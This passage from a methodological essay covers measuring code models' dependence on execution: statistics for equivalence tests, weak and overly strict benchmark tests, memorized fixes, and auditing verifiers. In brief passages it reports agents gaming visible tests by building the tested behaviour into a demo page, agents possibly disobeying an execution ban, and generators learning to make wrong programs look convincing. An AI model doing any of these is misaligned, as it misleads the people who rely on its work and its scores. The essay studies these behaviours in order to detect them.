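The choice of baseline also matters if the models were trained differently. The 60.8% comes from a model trained only to write programs, while the other two scores come from one also trained to predict outputs and use feedback. Maimon and colleagues report that the second model's first programs passed 57.8% of the time. Using that baseline, simulation recovered 5.4 of 7.5 points, or 72%.

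The 72% compares simulated feedback with real feedback for one fixed model, and the 53% compares complete training methods. A developer choosing between methods needs the 53%, because repairing first drafts is no benefit if the method itself made them weaker.

Neither figure shows whether training made CWM less dependent on execution. The trained model lost 2.1 points on DMC when its own predictions replaced the real outputs. Maimon and colleagues tested the released CWM in the loop with simulated outputs but not with real ones, so the loss before training is unknown.

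### When a model estimates its own pass rate

It is tempting to save the cost of hidden tests by asking the model which of its programs are correct. If it accepts 60% of them and 60% would pass, its judgment seems to have replaced the tests. But suppose these are its verdicts on 100 programs:

| | Pass the hidden tests | Fail the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 50 | 10 |
| Model rejects | 10 | 30 |

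The model accepts 60 programs and 60 programs pass, so the gap between the acceptance rate and the pass rate is zero. But 20 of the model's verdicts are wrong. It accepts 10 faulty programs, one in six of those it accepts, and rejects 10 correct ones, so the errors cancel out.

This gap also changes with the quality of the code, as does Crupi and colleagues' measure of whether models overrate code. The model above accepts 25% of the incorrect programs and rejects about 17% of the correct ones. If 80 of the 100 programs were correct and these error rates stayed the same, it would accept about 72, a gap of 8 points.

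Even a model with a large gap can make useful judgments. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that coding agents also overestimated their success, on tasks where they succeeded 22% to 35% of the time. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's verdicts with test results program by program, and report both how often it accepts failing programs and how often it rejects passing ones.

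### How many problems the comparison needs

A claim that withdrawing execution makes no practical difference requires an equivalence test. With 100 issues per benchmark, only one of Lin and colleagues' six comparisons passed theirs. The number of problems needed depends on the share whose outcome changes between the two conditions, which was 11% for Claude Code on SWE-bench Lite. If $p_{\text{disc}}$ is this share, $\delta$ is the margin and the true difference is zero, the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is approximately

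$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p_{\text{disc}}}{\delta^2} = \frac{8.57 \times 0.11}{0.05^2} \approx 380$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each one-sided test. The 1.282 comes from dividing the 20% chance of failure equally between the two ends of the margin. The required number rises quickly under less favorable assumptions:

| Problems that change outcome | Margin | True loss | Problems needed |
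|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5 points | 0 | 380 |
| 15% | 5 points | 0 | 510 |
| 11% | 5 points | 2 points | 760 |
| 11% | 3 points | 0 | 1,050 |
| 11% | 2 points | 0 | 2,360 |

With 100 problems and 11 changed outcomes, the 90% interval extends about 5.5 points in each direction. By the usual formula, the interval would exceed the 5-point margin however those 11 were split between gains and losses, so this comparison couldn't have shown Claude Code's results with and without execution to be equivalent.

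A conventional test of whether there is any difference would also have missed a lot. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, gives the smallest effect that such a test detects 80% of the time:

$$\text{MDE} = (1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

For 11% and 100 problems this is 9.3 points. According to the paper, finding no significant difference establishes very little, even with 200 questions.

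These calculations already account for using the same problems in both conditions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends as an easy way to reduce noise. For Claude Code on Lite, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points with this pairing. It would be about 6.8 with a different set of 100 issues for each condition, so pairing reduces the standard error about as much as using four times as many problems would.

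Measuring a change in dependence is harder because it is a difference between two differences. If the noise in the two is independent, the variance doubles, and the number of problems needed rises from 380 to about 750, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Testing several benchmarks or trained versions requires still more problems, because the results must be corrected for multiple comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains this effect and advises researchers planning a benchmark to choose in advance the gap they want to detect.

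Running each problem several times can partly make up for having too few problems. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make a narrow set of problems more representative. According to an analysis of ten-run experiments on SWE-bench Verified, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

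Repeating the unrestricted condition measures how much results vary by chance. If two identical runs disagree on 10 of 100 issues, then 11 disagreements between a run with execution banned and an unrestricted run are about what chance would produce.

### Weak tests and remembered fixes

So far, a program has counted as correct if it passes the hidden tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption for 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests missed. They then created plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the original patches, or 19.8%.

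One issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail with a password stored as a number.

The 19.8% is uncertain because the stronger tests can be wrong too. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove added tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference patch. The paper also stresses that the number of rejected patches depends on the revised tests being right. An earlier study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect.

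Weak tests can distort this measure because they inflate some scores more than others. With stronger tests, the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and the second from 77.4% to 65.4%, so the second overtook the first. The two drops differ by 4.6 points, which is about as large as the biggest change in dependence for the final Dockerless model. Researchers should therefore recalculate all four pass rates with stronger tests and check whether the change in dependence remains.

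Tests that are too strict cause a different error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. An agent can't discover the required name by running its own tests.

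OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. If faulty tests make a model fail 30% of the problems with or without execution, a 10-point loss on the sound problems will appear as a 7-point loss overall. The effect on Pro is less simple because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient.

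Memorization can also make a model's dependence on execution look smaller than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required the parameter `edit_only`, though the description didn't, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. If new training data includes the benchmark's fixes, a model's score without execution can rise even if its reasoning hasn't improved. To avoid this, researchers need problems that are newer than the training data of both model versions they compare.

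A program can even pass good tests without being what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two agents rebuild a data table as a reusable library for another web framework, and graded the results with 222 tests. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and passed 148 to 189 of them. In another 12 runs, they could run the tests and see which ones passed, but couldn't read the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161.

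In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, however, the agent had built some of the tested behavior into a demo page, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. Access to the tests raised the pass rate enormously, but the library improved less than that increase suggests. This setup is extreme because the agents could run the same tests that graded them. The four-score design avoids this problem by denying access to the hidden tests in both conditions.

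Formal proofs don't solve this problem completely. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write algorithms in Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker. Gemini 3 Flash satisfied the checker on 55.8% of the problems, but the figure fell to 40.3% after another language model checked whether each program used the requested algorithm.

### Checking the verifier as the generator changes

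If researchers know a verifier's error rates, they can use its verdicts to estimate the true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction. With $q$ for the share of programs the verifier accepts, $a$ for its false acceptance rate and $r$ for its false rejection rate, the estimated pass rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - r}$$

For the 100 programs above, this is (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.167), or 60%, which is correct. The formula would also give the right answer if the generator improved and the error rates stayed the same.

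Training can change those rates, though. Suppose it makes the generator's wrong programs more convincing, so the verifier's false acceptance rate doubles to 50%. The true pass rate is still 60%, but the verifier now accepts 70 of the 100 programs, of which 50 are correct and 20 wrong. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.583, or 77%. The researchers would report a gain of 17 points even though the true pass rate had not changed.

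*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this kind of mismatch, and also that corrections based on small labeled samples can be unstable. It adds that its diagnostics wouldn't detect a difference between the answers used to measure the error rates and the answers being judged. A generator trained against a verifier is likely to produce such a difference.

Running a random sample of programs at regular intervals can reveal a rise in the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the example, this share rises from 17% to 29%. The difference is about two standard errors with 100 accepted programs in each sample, and almost three with 200. Estimating the false rejection rate requires running a sample of rejected programs too.

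Running tests on only a sample of attempts to audit the model requires far fewer test runs than using tests as the reward. Training an agent with Dockerless took 50 steps, or about 25,600 attempts if each step covered 64 issues with eight attempts each. Testing 1,000 of those attempts would cover about 4% of them.

The sample has to be random across all the training problems, including those that are hard to run. If researchers check only repositories that are easy to set up, they learn little about the verifier's errors on the rest, where replacing execution would be most useful. For some of the hard ones, people may have to build an environment or review the patches by hand.

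### What to report

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| All four pass rates, with the number of problems and runs | Dependence can fall because the model got worse at using execution |
| Dependence before and after training, with an interval for the change | Four noisy scores go into the change |
| The equivalence margin, chosen before the experiment | A margin chosen afterwards can fit almost any result |
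| Problems that changed outcome in each direction, and how many change between identical runs | Some changes happen by chance |
| What the ban blocked, and how many test runs the model attempted, completed and could use | Agents may disobey a ban or get partial feedback |
| Tokens and time in each condition | Extra attempts or longer reasoning may explain a gain |
| The three scores behind any recovered share, and the training of each model | The ratio is unstable when execution adds little, and it depends on the baseline |
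| False acceptances and false rejections on the trained generator's own programs | Equal pass rates can hide wrong verdicts, and old error rates may no longer apply |
| Results with strengthened tests and on problems newer than the training data | Weak tests and memorized fixes can change the measured dependence |
| Where execution remained: labels, reward, feedback, evaluation and audits | A model that runs no tests while working may still rely on test results from training |
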